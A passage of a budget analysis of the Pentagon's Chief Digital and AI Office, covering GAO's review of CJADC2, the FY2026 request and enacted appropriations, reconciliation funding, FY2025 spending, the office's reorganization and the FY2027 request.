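The most thorough public assessment is GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), which covers the CDAO's largest program and the services' related work. GAO reviewed planning documents and interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands between December 2022 and April 2025, closely matching the period of these three budgets. By then the Pentagon had renamed the effort Combined JADC2, or CJADC2, to include allies.

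JADC2 is meant to solve the problem of what GAO calls "swivel chair" analysis, in which analysts in an operations center read data from several systems on separate screens and type it into another by hand. GAO found that some focused efforts to replace it were producing results. But six years after setting out the goals, the Pentagon still had no framework to guide investment across the department or measure progress. The services and commands were building their own systems largely in isolation, and the Pentagon had not widely shared the lessons of its experiments, which risked duplicated work.

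More money would not have removed some of the obstacles. GAO singled out overly restrictive classification, which stops commands from sharing data even when their systems can connect. Officials knew of no one working on a solution, and CJADC2's leaders told GAO that such problems were beyond their purview. The CDAO shared responsibility for this, because it and the Joint Staff co-chaired the team that coordinated CJADC2.

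These findings mean that JADC2's budget is a poor guide to its progress, which the Pentagon had no agreed way to measure. They do not establish whether the CDAO spent its $359 million well. The CDAO's line was equal to only about 16 percent of the more than $1.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for CJADC2 in FY2025.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon create an investment framework with measures of progress, set up a way to share lessons, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with two of the three recommendations and partly agreed with the third.

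## FY2026: the rearranged request, the reconciliation money and the enacted bill

The Pentagon's FY2026 request, published in June 2025, left almost no money in the CDAO's main line and made the previously small Alpha-1 line the largest in the office's research budget. It also added a software line of more than $400 million. The figures below again cover research money and exclude the NDAA's authorizations.

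### How the request rearranged the lines

The Department of Defense set the request beside the amounts in its own FY2025 plan, which had taken the place of line-item appropriations that year:

| Line ($ million) | FY2025 plan | FY2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main line | 382.961 | 9.196 | −373.765 |
| Alpha-1 | 53.307 | 441.821 | +388.514 |
| JADC2 | 301.320 | 297.801 | −3.519 |
| Management line | 9.262 | none | −9.262 |
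| Older lines together | 746.850 | 748.818 | +1.968 |
| New software line | none | 402.783 | +402.783 |
| Total | 746.850 | 1,151.601 | +404.751 |

The request for Alpha-1 was more than eight times the previous year's amount, but the older lines together grew by only 0.3 percent. The simplest explanation is that the Pentagon moved most of the main line's work into Alpha-1, and nearly all the growth was in the new software line. But the software line is only slightly larger than the amount that left the main line, so the Pentagon may instead have moved platforms such as Advana into the software line and expanded Alpha-1 with new work. Either way, the request for the whole group rose by 54 percent, while the regular request for the defense-wide research account fell by almost 4 percent.

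The JADC2 request was nearly level with FY2025, but the line may not cover the same work. In FY2025 the Pentagon had moved $79.275 million for the Joint Fires Network into it. For FY2026 the Pentagon listed the network on separate lines, with $10 million in regular funds and $24 million expected from reconciliation. If all of the network's work left the JADC2 line, the request for everything else in that line rose by about 34 percent, from $222.045 million to $297.801 million. The R-1 does not show how much of the network's work stayed.

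Alpha-1 also covers more than tools for building AI. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* describes shared computing environments for work with allies. One is unclassified and supports operations related to Ukraine, and another is a classified development environment for AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The Pentagon may have kept paying for responsible AI after the management line ended. According to HigherGov, the plans for FY2026 still included pilots of the Responsible AI Toolkit and new tools for testing safety and performance. The CDAO was consolidating this work and handing parts of it to its other directorates so that it could manage AI assurance as a whole. That is a reasonable justification, but from FY2026 no budget line shows how much the Pentagon spends on these tools.

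### The software line

The new line, program element 0608140D8Z, is called "Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities - Software Pilot Program". It belongs to budget activity 8, which Congress created so that selected software programs could pay for development, purchase and upkeep from a single line instead of separate accounts.

This flexibility makes the 54 percent rise hard to interpret. If the Pentagon moved the running costs of existing platforms into the new line, much of the rise was transferred from another account, but if the operating budget stayed the same, the line is new money. The R-1 does not show which happened because it leaves out operating money.

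It also does not name the office in charge. It lists the line under the Office of the Secretary of Defense, along with the CDAO's other lines, and the line's title fits department-wide platforms like Advana. The totals here therefore count it as a CDAO line, but its $402.783 million is less certain than the rest.

Regular funding for software pilots in the defense-wide research account was $49.526 million in FY2025. The FY2026 request was $513.219 million, and this line made up more than three quarters of it.

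### What Congress enacted

The appropriations act became law on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year. Congress kept the new arrangement of budget lines but cut the two lines that accounted for the growth. The last column comes from the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026), which the comptroller sent to the committees in March.

| Line, FY2026 ($ million) | Requested | Cuts | Additions | Appropriated | After small-business reduction |
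|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main line | 9.196 | none | none | 9.196 | 9.066 |
| Alpha-1 | 441.821 | −60.970 | +20.700 | 401.551 | 395.882 |
| JADC2 | 297.801 | none | none | 297.801 | 293.597 |
| Software line | 402.783 | −10.000 | none | 392.783 | 387.238 |
| Total | 1,151.601 | −70.970 | +20.700 | 1,101.331 | 1,085.783 |

Congress cut the Alpha-1 request by 14 percent and the software line by 2.5 percent, citing "insufficient information" for both. The table does not list what was missing, though a line that grows eightfold in a year needs detailed justification.

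Appropriators made the same complaint about other research programs. They cut $18 million from the $20.343 million requested for Multi-Domain Joint Operations for this reason. They gave more detail about the $400 million cut to the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges. They said the center had failed to give clear and consistent figures for what it wanted from the regular budget, what it wanted from reconciliation, and what it later received. The Pentagon had also divided the Alpha-1 request between the regular budget and reconciliation, so similar confusion may have contributed to its cut.

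Congress added $15 million to Alpha-1 for an "autonomy enterprise platform", which it had also funded in FY2024, and $5.7 million for "AI-ready data". The Pentagon must award such increases competitively, or give them to programs that have won competitive awards before.

Congress also added AI money outside the CDAO. The Defense Innovation Unit received $10 million for more energy-efficient AI training and computing, and the Army received $10 million in operating money for "AI integration". The CDAO, like the JAIC before it, was one of several recipients of military AI funding.

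Section 8151 of the act then cut each of the four lines by about 1.4 percent in connection with federal small-business research programs. In FY2024, a similar deduction seems to have appeared only later, in the spending figures. The fairer figure to compare with earlier appropriations is therefore $1,101.331 million, 47 percent above the FY2025 plan.

The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) gives the same reduced amounts as the FY2026 enacted figures for all four lines. The administration began using "Department of War" as a second name for the Pentagon in September 2025. Final FY2026 spending should appear in the FY2028 request.

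### The reconciliation money

In July 2025 Congress passed a reconciliation law, Public Law 119-21, which gave the Pentagon $156.216 billion outside the annual appropriations process. The law assigned sums to broad purposes, including $250 million for the "artificial intelligence ecosystem," $250 million for AI work at Cyber Command, and $145 million for AI in one-way attack drones and naval systems.

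The Pentagon had built its FY2026 request around this law before it passed, and expected $140.749 million from it for Alpha-1. The CDAO's lines ended up with almost four times as much:

| Line ($ million) | Expected, June 2025 | Reported in January 2026 | Spending plan, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main line | none | none | 5.000 |
| Alpha-1 | 140.749 | none | 250.000 |
| JADC2 | none | 275.000 | 275.000 |
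| Software line | none | none | none |
| Total | 140.749 | 275.000 | 530.000 |

Alpha-1's $250 million probably came from the law's provision for the AI ecosystem, which is the same amount. The full $530 million was about 2 percent of the reconciliation money that the Pentagon planned to put into the defense-wide research account in FY2026.

Together the two sources gave the four lines $1,615.783 million, a third of it from reconciliation. Alpha-1 received $645.882 million, 11 percent more than the $582.570 million the Pentagon had originally sought for it from both sources. Appropriators had cut the program's funding, but reconciliation returned about four times what they removed.

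Congress oversees this money less tightly than an annual appropriation. The reconciliation law set amounts by purpose, and the Pentagon then chose the budget lines. The figures in the "Mandatory" column of the January statement come from the first part of the Pentagon's spending plan and are not decisions by the appropriators. The FY2026 DD 1414 covers only the annual act, so it sets no baseline for later movements of the $530 million.

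The plan also changed after January. The amount for the comptroller's information technology projects fell from $109 million in the January table to $14 million in the April R-1, and the amount for the Joint Fires Network fell from $24 million to about $10 million. Alpha-1's $250 million first appeared in the April R-1.

Appropriators objected most strongly over Golden Dome, the planned missile defense shield, which received $23 billion from the law. They wrote that the Pentagon had not supplied complete budget details and that they could not properly assess the program's resources when they wrote the annual bill. They did not make this complaint about the CDAO's much smaller share, though it was funded under the same arrangement.

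The Pentagon reported $26.582 billion in shortfalls where the reconciliation law did not match what the request had assumed. Congress had only $8.429 billion more than the request to work with in the annual act, so it could not fill most of the gaps.

Reconciliation had practical advantages for a technology office. The law passed seven months before the annual act, and its money remains available until the end of September 2029, two years longer than FY2026 research funds. But the money was provided only once, so an office that uses it for staff or software subscriptions will need regular appropriations to continue them.

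### Where the FY2025 money went

The April 2026 R-1 also has the first actuals for FY2025. The Department of War figures show that the lines ended the year well away from the Pentagon's plan:

| Line, FY2025 ($ million) | Plan of May 2025 | Spent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main line | 382.961 | 330.307 | −52.654 |
| JADC2 | 301.320 | 413.203 | +111.883 |
| Alpha-1 | 53.307 | 48.506 | −4.801 |
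| Management line | 9.262 | 8.923 | −0.339 |
| Intelligence line | none | 10.315 | +10.315 |
| Total | 746.850 | 811.254 | +64.404 |

The total is nearly the same as the $811.131 million spent in FY2024, but JADC2's share rose from 44 to 51 percent. The management line finished 3.7 percent below plan, as it did the year before, and the small-business deduction again looks like the reason. An equal deduction would explain about $14 million of the main line's shortfall, so the other $39 million or so must have gone elsewhere.

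That is more than the Pentagon could move out of a research line without the committees' approval, and JADC2's gain was several times the $15 million limit. The R-1 does not identify the source of JADC2's extra money, which could have come from an approved reprogramming or a transfer. It could also include reconciliation money, because the law made those funds available before FY2025 ended.

### A reorganized office

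In August 2025, while Congress was considering this budget, the Pentagon moved the CDAO from the deputy secretary's direct supervision to that of the under secretary for research and engineering. This put the office beside DARPA and under an official whose main job is technology, which should make it easier to turn research into working systems. It also added a layer between the office and the deputy secretary, who can order the military services to share data. Losing direct access was a real drawback, because GAO had found a few months earlier that the services and commands were building their command systems largely in isolation.

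Advana lost staff and contractors during 2025. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to restructure it, separating the financial data needed for audits from a broader platform for military data and AI. The rationale was that one system had been serving two quite different groups of users. Both events are hard to judge from the budget. The main line shrank in the year Advana lost people, but that line also paid for digital services, testing and training, and the R-1 does not link the decrease to Advana's losses. From FY2026 the main line is too small to fund a platform of Advana's size, and no other research line names Advana.

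In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its personnel access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. None of the budget lines listed here is specific to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon could pay for such a service from the software line, Alpha-1's reconciliation money or the operating account, but the public tables do not show which it chose.

All three changes came after the June 2025 request, so they cannot explain why the Pentagon rearranged the lines. The request fits a preference for shared platforms over separate projects. For instance, the Army's three research lines for AI and machine learning fell by about a third, from $60.891 million in FY2025 to $41.244 million in the request. That drop may have little to do with AI in particular, because the Army's regular requests for applied research and advanced technology both fell by more than a quarter.

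The FY2027 request is a clearer sign of the Pentagon's priorities. It includes $969.825 million in regular funds and $500 million in mandatory funds for Alpha-1. It also includes $2,109.895 million for JADC2, about seven times that line's regular FY2026 funding. The software line would rise by 24 percent, to $481.775 million.

Even these sums are small beside the FY2027 request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which has a separate research line. The group received $225.9 million in FY2026, all from reconciliation. For FY2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, with $53.6 billion to come from mandatory funding and $1 billion from the annual appropriations act.
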